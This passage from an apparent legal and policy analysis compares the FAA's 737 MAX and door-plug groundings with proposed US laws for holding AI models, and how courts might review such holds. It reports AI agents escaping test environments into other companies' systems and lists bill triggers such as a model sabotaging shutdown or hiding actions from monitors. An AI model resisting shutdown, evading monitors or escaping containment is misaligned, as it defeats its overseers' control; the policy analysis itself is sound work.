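Elwell set out his evidence in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019). Wreckage from the Ethiopian crash showed how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff. This and refined satellite data suggested similarities to the Lion Air crash that justified investigating "the possibility of a shared cause". So even the most cautious of these regulators grounded the aircraft before anyone had established the cause.

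The FAA had some reason to wait for data, because early reports about a crash are often wrong and a grounding is expensive. But two crashes of a new model within five months are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the FAA already knew of a dangerous fault in the design. No one died because of the three-day delay after the second crash. Relying on a change to the flight manual after the first crash was a far more serious mistake.

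The order let aircraft already in the air finish their flights, and it allowed the FAA to permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs or testing. These exceptions let Boeing develop a repair while the aircraft stayed out of service, which would have been impossible under a ban on all flights.

### How the MAX returned

Elwell's order had no end date and no technical conditions. He promised only to lift it once it was "no longer necessary to address an emergency". The FAA published its proposed conditions on August 6, 2020, nearly 17 months later, and took public comments before making them final on November 18. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required airlines to do the following to each aircraft:

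- install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time;
- install new display software that warns pilots when the sensors disagree;
- separate certain wires in the tail controls, which could take 79 hours of work;
- add new emergency checklists to the flight manual;
- test the sensors, then fly the aircraft without passengers to at least 20,000 feet and fix any faults.

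The new software also lets MCAS act only once each time the nose rises too high, and limits its force so that pilots can overcome it with the control column alone. Airlines had to follow stricter rules for flying with certain flight-control functions out of order.

The FAA separately required pilots to train in a full flight simulator. In September, it had tested the checklists and Boeing's proposed training with regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union, using airline pilots of varied experience. A separate board reviewed the redesign of MCAS. Its members came from the Air Force, NASA and a federal transport research center, along with FAA specialists who had not worked on the original approval.

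Some of the conditions went beyond the fault that caused the crashes. One concerned wiring, and a commenter objected that the wiring had nothing to do with the repeated nose-down commands. The FAA replied that when Boeing re-examined the tail controls, it found that the wires did not meet an existing safety standard. A long hold gives officials time to discover other problems, so the company may face more conditions than it expected. But anyone could check the wiring condition against a published rule, which was not true of the requirement that US Steel keep its name.

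The FAA received about 230 submissions, many of them highly technical. Thirty concerned the number of sensors, and many of those called for a third. The FAA answered that two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement and shut MCAS down, because pilots can safely fly and land the aircraft without it. The comments led to small changes, such as a simpler checklist for unreliable airspeed readings, but their main value was probably that the FAA had to explain its reasoning in public.

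Families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims were among those who asked for the underlying data. The FAA refused because the law protects manufacturers' trade secrets, and argued that Boeing and other companies would share less with it if it released the data. The agency did publish a technical summary of nearly 100 pages, which gave outside engineers enough detail to criticize the design. The White House has released nothing comparable about its review of GPT-5.6.

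Steve Dickson, by then the FAA's administrator, lifted the order on November 18, 2020. The change took effect for the existing US fleet two days later, when the new directive made the repairs compulsory, so airlines could not legally carry passengers on an unrepaired aircraft at any point during the transition. FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) explains that the directive made a general ban unnecessary.

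### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 over Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board suffered minor injuries. The next day the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 aircraft with the same plug. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2024) prohibited further flight until the owner had inspected the aircraft by an approved method and corrected any faults. Unlike the 2019 order, this directive stated from the start what kind of work would end the hold, though the FAA had yet to approve the method.

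The FAA and Boeing took longer than expected to agree on an inspection method. Alaska Airlines returned 18 aircraft to service on January 6 because it had recently inspected their plugs, but withdrew them after hearing from the FAA. On January 8 the agency approved a procedure that Boeing had proposed. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) records that Boeing was revising the procedure the next day in response to feedback. The FAA then required trial inspections of 40 aircraft and reviewed the results before approving anything further.

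On January 24 the FAA (2024) approved a final procedure. Mechanics had to check specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine both plugs and dozens of related parts, tighten fasteners and repair any damage. Each aircraft could return to service as soon as it passed, so one with damaged parts did not delay the rest. Alaska Airlines resumed flights with the first cleared aircraft two days later.

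The FAA dealt with Boeing's factory separately. It refused to let the company increase MAX production, began an investigation and sent in more inspectors. This let sound aircraft fly while the FAA kept pressure on Boeing over its poor manufacturing.

### Why the conditions were workable

In both groundings, engineers could trace the danger to a physical part or a specific piece of software. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the Alaska Airlines plug and never replaced them. Michigan Public (2025) reported that any one of the bolts could have prevented the blowout. Investigators never learned who had closed the plug, but mechanics could inspect other aircraft without knowing that, by checking whether the bolts were there.

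Regulators have let grounded aircraft fly again before investigators had fully explained what went wrong. The FAA cleared the Boeing 737 MAX two years before Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022, although Indonesian investigators had finished their report on the Lion Air crash in 2019. The 737 MAX 9 returned to service 17 months before the NTSB announced in June 2025 its conclusions on the door plug blowout. Officials can sometimes accept protection against a failure they cannot yet explain. In 2013 the FAA let Boeing's 787 fly again after battery fires, before investigators knew why the batteries had overheated, because Boeing had redesigned the battery and enclosed it in a steel box that could contain a fire.

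Regulators could also test each repair. Test pilots could simulate a faulty sensor and watch the new software shut MCAS off. A flaw in an AI model's safeguards may have no repair that anyone can verify as directly.

The FAA could also count the aircraft. Every airliner has a registration, a serial number and maintenance records kept by its airline, and an airline cannot copy a grounded aircraft or fly it in secret. The 2020 directive covered 72 aircraft on the US register and the 2024 directive covered 144, so officials could confirm that operators had repaired every one.

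The NTSB's independence was useful for a different reason, because it does not approve aircraft and so had no earlier decision of its own to defend. Its report *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blamed Boeing's training and oversight of factory workers for the accident and listed the FAA's weak surveillance as a contributing cause. The FAA would have been less likely to reach that second conclusion about itself.

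### Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft

The FAA has long authorized Boeing employees to check on its behalf that designs and finished aircraft meet safety rules. One advantage is that the manufacturer knows its aircraft best. Elwell told senators in March 2019 that the FAA would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

The MAX crashes exposed the weakness of this arrangement. An agency that depends on a company for information may not know which questions to ask. In October 2019 a panel of US and foreign regulators concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, and had too little involvement, to assess it independently. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. As a result, airlines' manuals and training materials did not mention the software.

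Several commenters raised this problem in 2020. The FAA declined to address it in the directive because it was unrelated to the specific fault. That kept the conditions for lifting the grounding manageable, but it left Congress to examine how the FAA had missed the fault.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who do the work it delegates to manufacturers, and companies may not interfere with them. Before delegating findings about critical systems, the agency must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The Act also created an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing's structure still left room for retaliation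 against employees who raised safety concerns.

The FAA had also taken back the final check of every new MAX in 2019 and of the 787 in 2022. This did not prevent the door-plug accident. The Alaska Airlines aircraft was about two months old, and the FAA had issued its airworthiness certificate, but the cabin wall hid the missing bolts. Boeing had also failed to document the work on the plug, so no quality inspector checked it, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*. Having the government do the final check instead of the company is of little use if neither inspector can see the defect.

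In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing began doing the final checks in alternate weeks. Their inspectors reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the agency returned the job to Boeing for both models (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 aircraft a month. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the change would free government inspectors to look for defects earlier in manufacturing, which is when Boeing's workers had left out the bolts.

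## Bills in Congress that would create a power to hold models

As of early December 2026, no US law gives an official an explicit power to hold an AI model. Two House bills from July 2026 would create that power. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary shut one down after a serious incident. A draft that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers would require the government to persuade a judge first. A 2025 Senate bill would bar companies from releasing a model unless they take part in federal testing.

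### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte and Trahan drew the bill from a much broader draft they had already negotiated, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

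Section 8 of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so a company could not keep using a held model to build its successor. An order could apply only to certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while a specified safeguard was missing. In June, Lutnick could have used such an order to restrict Fable 5 until Anthropic had installed its new classifier.

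The secretary must find an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill builds up in stages. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
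- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the harm is years away, so a secretary might treat almost any material risk as imminent. A judge would probably expect "imminent" to require something more. Congress could settle the point by stating how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

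The bill is also ambiguous on a point that would matter in a dispute like the one over Fable, where Anthropic's main defense was that other public models could find the same software flaws. The bill counts only weapons help "that is not publicly available", which seems to favor that defense. But its separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model. Officials could therefore argue that a rival's chatbot does not make dangerous help public. That reading makes some sense, because otherwise each developer could justify its release by pointing to someone else's.

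Section 8 also doesn't require the secretary to consider what people would lose if a useful model went offline. The bill's outside verifiers must weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but the secretary can order a hold based on its risks alone.

The power would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever the company's size. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

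### From provisional order to court

A hold under section 8 would run as follows.

1. The secretary gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard. If the danger is too urgent for this, the secretary can act first but must explain why in writing and promptly offer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It requires only a preliminary determination of the risk.
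3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
4. After that decision, or if the developer does not request a hearing in time, the secretary can replace the provisional order with a final one. This requires a written finding with its factual basis and reasons. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding about the current facts.
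5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

Every order must state what would end it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The secretary must lift the hold once the developer meets those conditions or the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. The second ground is a useful protection against unrelated demands, such as the one that US Steel keep its name, because a developer that had removed the danger could have the hold lifted without agreeing to them. The secretary must answer a request to lift the order within 14 days, less than half the time the FDA has.

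Courts might review few of these holds. No court could review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The hold on Fable lasted 18 days and the one on GPT-5.6 lasted 13, so both could have begun and ended as provisional orders. If the secretary let such an order lapse, or lifted it after a private bargain, the developer would never get a ruling on whether the evidence justified it. The secretary could not, however, issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and the first would lapse seven days after the hearing decision if no final order followed. A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could be free of the order by day 38. But the secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the hearing is still a review inside the department.

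The rule on evidence is more generous to companies than the *Ralls* decision, which entitled a foreign buyer only to unclassified material. Section 8 makes no exception for classified material in the hearing, so if the case against a model depended on NSA intelligence, the secretary would have to show it to the developer or proceed without it. Congress will probably want to change this before relying on the power against a sophisticated cyber threat.

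The secretary must send each order to four congressional committees within three days and report twice a year on the use of the power. The secretary must also publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift a hold, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and national security, but would not have to publish a provisional order that lapsed. Section 8 also does not require Commerce to publish methods for judging these risks, though if it has published any, the secretary must apply them before making a final finding.

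Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who willfully violated an order could face a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison.

### Who would raise the alarm

The secretary would depend on others to spot most dangers. The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator that Commerce licenses. This would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. If the evaluator decided that a model's safeguards were inadequate and that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case within 72 hours to the secretary, who would then decide whether to act.

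A new under secretary for AI security would license the evaluators and advise on each hold, but the secretary would not need the under secretary's agreement. A cabinet member would therefore make the final decision, as with suspending a marketed drug, rather than a technical official, as with a clinical hold. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), a commentary on the earlier draft, noted that Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. A secretary with that view might ignore a sound referral, and under the bill nobody else in the government could order a hold.

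Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, nevertheless made a strong case for legislating. He argued that, whether or not the order against Fable was wise, officials had used powers never designed for AI and had given the company no due process. He also thought the federal government needed to build up expertise before a crisis. His main objection was that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would override state rules for AI developers only on disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports, though without the three-year limit.

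### Whether export controls would remain available

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, likewise describes the clause as covering restrictions "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds".

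Whether the clause applies therefore depends on why officials act. In June, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence agencies would obtain Anthropic's models. On its face, a similar letter could still rest on export-control law, with no deadline, hearing or conditions for lifting the hold. A company in Anthropic's position could reply that the clause also applies when catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the reason. Sacks said publicly that the jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon, and help with a cyber weapon is one of the dangers the bill lists. But the company would have to show that officials feared imminent harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and a careful official could avoid leaving any record of that.

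This creates an odd incentive, because officials who feared a $2 billion cyberattack would have to give the developer all of section 8's protections, while officials who feared a $200 million one could use other laws and give it none. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on a model's capabilities, but that might also prevent ordinary export controls on sending model weights to a hostile state. It could instead extend the clause only to orders that cut off customers' remote access, which was the most disputed use of export law in June.

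The clause would do even less about informal pressure. It covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request like the one over GPT-5.6. But such a request is already unenforceable, and a company that complies to keep officials' goodwill is unlikely to sue them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) (H.R. 9917), from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, takes a different approach. It would let the homeland security secretary issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

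The bill recognizes four kinds of incident:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

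Only the second of these requires any harm. A model that hid a trivial shortcut from a monitoring system would technically have caused a covered incident, while one about to help someone build a weapon would not. The order against Fable would not have met this test, because Amazon's researchers had shown what people might do with the model, not that it had escaped anyone's control.

The secretary's response would have to be proportionate. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, end all access, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down completely. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving essential services to an earlier version. These would be useful because a sudden shutdown could itself disrupt a hospital or power company that relied on the model.

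The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI and offer it through a hosted service or similar channel. The model must also have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company that only published its model weights would probably fall outside the definition, although the secretary could revise it each year.

The developer would have limited protections. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to reply, and no reply would count as a refusal. This prevents officials from stalling an internal appeal, but the company might never learn why it lost. It could ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days of receiving it. A developer that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity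 for a hearing.

The order has no expiry date, and the secretary does not have to state what would end it. A company that had repaired its model could argue that the shutdown was no longer proportionate, but it would have to do so without knowing what officials wanted. In this respect the bill is closer to Lutnick's letter than to the FRONTIER Act. The two bills could also conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would override any other power to act on imminent catastrophic risk unless the law granting that power referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not.

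### An escape during a company's own test

Lieu's bill probably would not cover the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from test environments, even though a kill switch seems meant for such events. Under the bill, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing that takes place in a controlled environment, simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find flaws. The government's best argument is that the environment is no longer controlled once an agent is inside another company's computers. The developer could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing". The bill does not define that phrase, but it must mean tests that fail at least one of the three conditions for red-teaming, and a test that has spread beyond its environment is a natural example. On the present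 wording, the developer has the better case.

Like the EU's research exemption, the exclusion keeps legal risk from discouraging tests. But that purpose doesn't require protecting a company from the consequences of a break-in at another business. Lieu could limit the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because it requires no incident and covers development as well as release. Officials could use an escape as evidence of what a model might do next, but they would still have to connect it to a possible catastrophe. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for new containment language in the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

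### Anthropic's draft and the role of a court

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The document does not name Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, publicly defended it as the company's policy ideas put into legislative language.

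Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court in Washington for a hold, and the court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with casualty and damage thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act. It would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the House bill's threshold.

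Critics objected most to the instructions for the court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the model's outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that a hold would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the judge had no instruction to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The judge would have considered some of that harm earlier, when finding an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Still, listing only the harm from a hold at the final stage would favor the developer.

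The evaluators would also be weaker. They could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. This would affect holds because an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's main source of evidence about a model.

Cimino replied that the power to stop a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure with emergency court orders on workplace and chemical hazards, and accepted that the standard must not be so strict that officials can never use the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should take the model down first and argue afterwards. He added that under the workplace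 law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer.

That last point also shows that a court can act quickly. The heavier burden in Anthropic's draft is that the government must prove its case to a judge who gives no weight to its experts. On the public evidence from June, Commerce would probably have lost a case against Fable, because even a small, older model could reproduce the exploit demonstration. That might have been the right result, but if the jailbreak had been more serious, the model could have stayed public while officials assembled their evidence.

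Anthropic has an obvious interest here, as the only company to have faced a formal US order. Its experience is also a fair reason to want a judge involved. Lutnick lifted the hold in return for promises about future products, which a judge could not do. But the draft may not guarantee that a judge decides. Stanciuc reports that it would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said that it would leave export controls in place. If Cimino is right, officials who expected to lose in court could send another export-control letter instead.

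### Approval before release

The remaining option is to keep every covered model off the market until the government has examined it. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a version of this in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

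The bill stops short of a full license requirement, because a developer has to take part in the testing but its model does not have to reach a passing mark. The department would recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within about a year, and that system could include full licensing. Unlike the other bills, this bill requires the developer to satisfy the government before release, even if officials have not found a danger.

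Requiring a court hearing before the government can order a model switched off risks leaving a dangerous model running, while allowing the order first risks switching off a safe one. Suppose a model is already public on its developer's servers, and a court needs t days to decide. Waiting for the court has an expected harm of p × h × t, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous and h is the harm it would do each day if it were. Acting first has an expected loss of (1 − p) × s × t, where s is the daily loss from switching off a safe model. Both amounts are proportional to t, so a faster court reduces both without changing which is larger.

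If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, however, even a short wait could make a later order useless. An agency order works only if officials hear of the plan in time. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on a new model "before or when" the developer deploys it, according to the sponsors' summary, so Commerce might learn of a smaller company's release the same day. The largest developers' evaluators should know sooner. Examining models before release is much more reliable when the weights will be published.

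Examining every model before release is less useful for models on a company's servers, since flaws can be discovered after launch, as Fable's were. It would also delay safe models, and the delay would be longer if the testers were short of staff. For server-hosted models, an agency order followed quickly by independent review seems better, because officials can restore access if they were wrong. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to this, although it allows no ordinary court review for 45 days, which delays the independent review.

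### Where the bills stand

| Measure | Who decides | What triggers a hold | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident outside testing | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, on Commerce's petition | Foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | No sponsor or bill number when published; company promised revisions |
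| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy runs the tests | Release without taking part in testing | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; not law |

In mid-September Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, declined to say when it would vote on a bipartisan proposal for AI guardrails, apparently the FRONTIER Act. He said the vote might not come until 2027 (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Trahan and Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, were meanwhile urging House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but had not reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

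This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and every bill it has not passed expires then, so a vote next year would require the sponsors to reintroduce their bills. They could then address the summer's escapes from test environments, which came too late to shape the July texts. Anthropic would also have time to revise its draft. Cimino has said that the company will rewrite the section on state laws, but he promised only further discussion of the court's role.

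## How US courts would judge a hold on a model

Until Congress passes a bill like these, any formal hold on a model has to rely on a law written for another purpose. No court has yet ruled on such a hold. A developer that sued could argue that officials lacked the authority, gave it no fair hearing, restricted speech or acted out of spite. The lack of a fair hearing looks like the strongest argument against an order like the one that took Fable 5 offline. The closest precedents are two federal court rulings from a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The courts ruled on that label within a month of each other in 2026 and reached opposite results.

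### Authority under older statutes

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now interpret the statute themselves, but they can still give weight to an agency's view, especially one it has held consistently for years. That would hurt the Commerce Department in a dispute over remote access, because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long told companies that using cloud software is not an export.

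*Loper Bright* interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, however, and a developer mostly cannot use that act to challenge an export order. The developer must instead show that officials plainly exceeded their powers, and the Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that such claims rarely succeed. A judge could therefore think Commerce had misread the law and still uphold the order.

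The developer could also invoke the major-questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal, partly because the agency had found the power in a little-used section of an old law. Lutnick likewise relied on a provision that Commerce had reportedly never used. But he restricted only two models from one company, a much smaller step than reorganizing the power industry. A rule that every frontier developer must wait for approval would be much more vulnerable to this challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favors restricting dangerous models, concludes that such a rule would need new legislation.

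In February 2026, the Supreme Court again ruled on a new use of an old statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law on foreign threats, does not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major-questions doctrine, and the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The dissenters would not have applied the doctrine to foreign affairs.

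The ruling gives a developer limited help, because tariffs are a tax, which the 1977 law never mentions, whereas the export-control statute expressly allows Commerce to require licenses. The government stretched that statute in June by treating a customer's use of a model as an export. Still, the decision shows that a majority of the justices will read a national-security statute closely even when the president says there is an emergency.

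Officials would also find it hard to switch to the emergency-powers law if a court rejected their use of export controls. As Harvard Law Review notes, that law bars restrictions on "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit that Fable and its answers qualify. In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on the same exception when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban Chinese-owned TikTok.

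A statute such as the FRONTIER Act would remove most of these objections, because Congress would have plainly authorized holds. Lawyers would then argue mainly about whether the facts met the standard and whether the procedure was fair.

### What the developer stands to lose

Due process protects a company only if the government takes away a protected interest. If a hold comes after release, the developer can point to paying customers and to contracts it can no longer perform, but before release it has a finished model and a hope of selling it. The Supreme Court held in *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972) that a person needs a legitimate claim to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it.

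Even so, a developer probably has a protected interest before release. It owns the model outright and currently needs nobody's permission to sell it. In *Ralls*, the wind-farm company's ownership was enough, even though the company knew that the president might undo the purchase. A license requirement could weaken the claim. If officials had complete discretion to refuse a license, an applicant would have little more than a hope of getting one. But a developer whose model passed a set test would have a strong claim to approval if the law required officials to approve any model that passed. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins.

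In export cases, the government can reply that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, as the Supreme Court said in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea. This would help defend a ban on foreign customers. The argument is less convincing when the order leads the company to shut out Americans too, although Commerce would say that Anthropic chose to do that.

Harm to a company's reputation can give it another protected interest if it also loses a legal right. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) applied this rule to a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had publicly listed Hesai as a "Chinese military company", which made it ineligible for certain federal contracts, grants and loans. The court held that the label and the lost eligibility together entitled Hesai to due process. A developer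 could make the same argument after officials called it reckless and barred it from selling its newest model, even if it had not yet sold any subscriptions.

Customers have a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that residents had no right to a hearing before officials cut off their nursing home's funding, because the decision affected them only indirectly. Legion was in a similar position, which may be partly why it argued mainly about authority.

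### Acting first and holding the hearing later

For more than a century, courts have allowed summary action, in which the government acts before holding a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the company wanted a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, reasoning that the owner could sue for damages afterwards if the food had been sound. A developer that got a hold overturned could release its model but usually couldn't recover the lost sales, because federal law gives the government broad immunity from claims for sales lost through an official's policy judgment.

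*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981) is a closer match because it concerned orders to stop work. Federal inspectors could shut a mine at once if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. The operator could ask for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme, which defined what counted as an emergency and allowed mistakes to be corrected quickly.

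In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court unanimously accepted a much longer wait. Banking regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with a felony, and he might not get a decision until 90 days after asking for a hearing. The justices allowed this largely because the grand jury, an independent body, had already found reason to believe he had committed a crime. No comparable body had examined the case against Fable before Lutnick sent his letter. Amazon's researchers had reported a technique, but that is not an independent finding that the public was in danger.

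By this comparison, courts would probably find the FRONTIER Act's procedures adequate, because the secretary must decide within 30 days of a hearing request, well inside the time allowed in *Mallen*. But the bill has no equivalent of the grand jury or of the mining law's five-day answer, and adding either would make it more likely to be upheld.

Officials cannot skip notice just by citing national security. In *Hesai*, the government argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to Beijing. Garcia answered that officials must show a need for surprise in the particular case, and they had not explained how a publicly traded company that was already on the list would use a warning to evade it. He contrasted the case with an earlier one about a yacht, which officials could seize without notice because the owner might sail it away or hide it. A day's notice could likewise put model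 weights out of reach if the developer is about to publish them, but it usually would not do so for a model kept on the company's own servers.

A model that stays online can be misused while the company writes its reply. The government would need to show that this danger was urgent, which would be easier for a model already in public use than for one awaiting release.

### Eighteen days under the *Mathews* test

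The hold on Fable 5 shows how the three *Mathews* factors might apply. The private interest was large, because Anthropic lost its newest product for 18 days with no realistic prospect of compensation. A court would also look at how long the hold could have lasted, and Lutnick's letter set no end date. Montrym, the Massachusetts driver, by contrast, knew he would get his license back within 90 days.

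The risk of error was considerable, because the facts were technical and officials described them orally. Anthropic's later tests on weaker models were the kind of evidence a hearing should bring out. The supply-chain dispute, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), illustrates the risk. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had feared Anthropic could switch off or alter its model during a military operation. The company had no such access to models already deployed, and could have explained this if asked.

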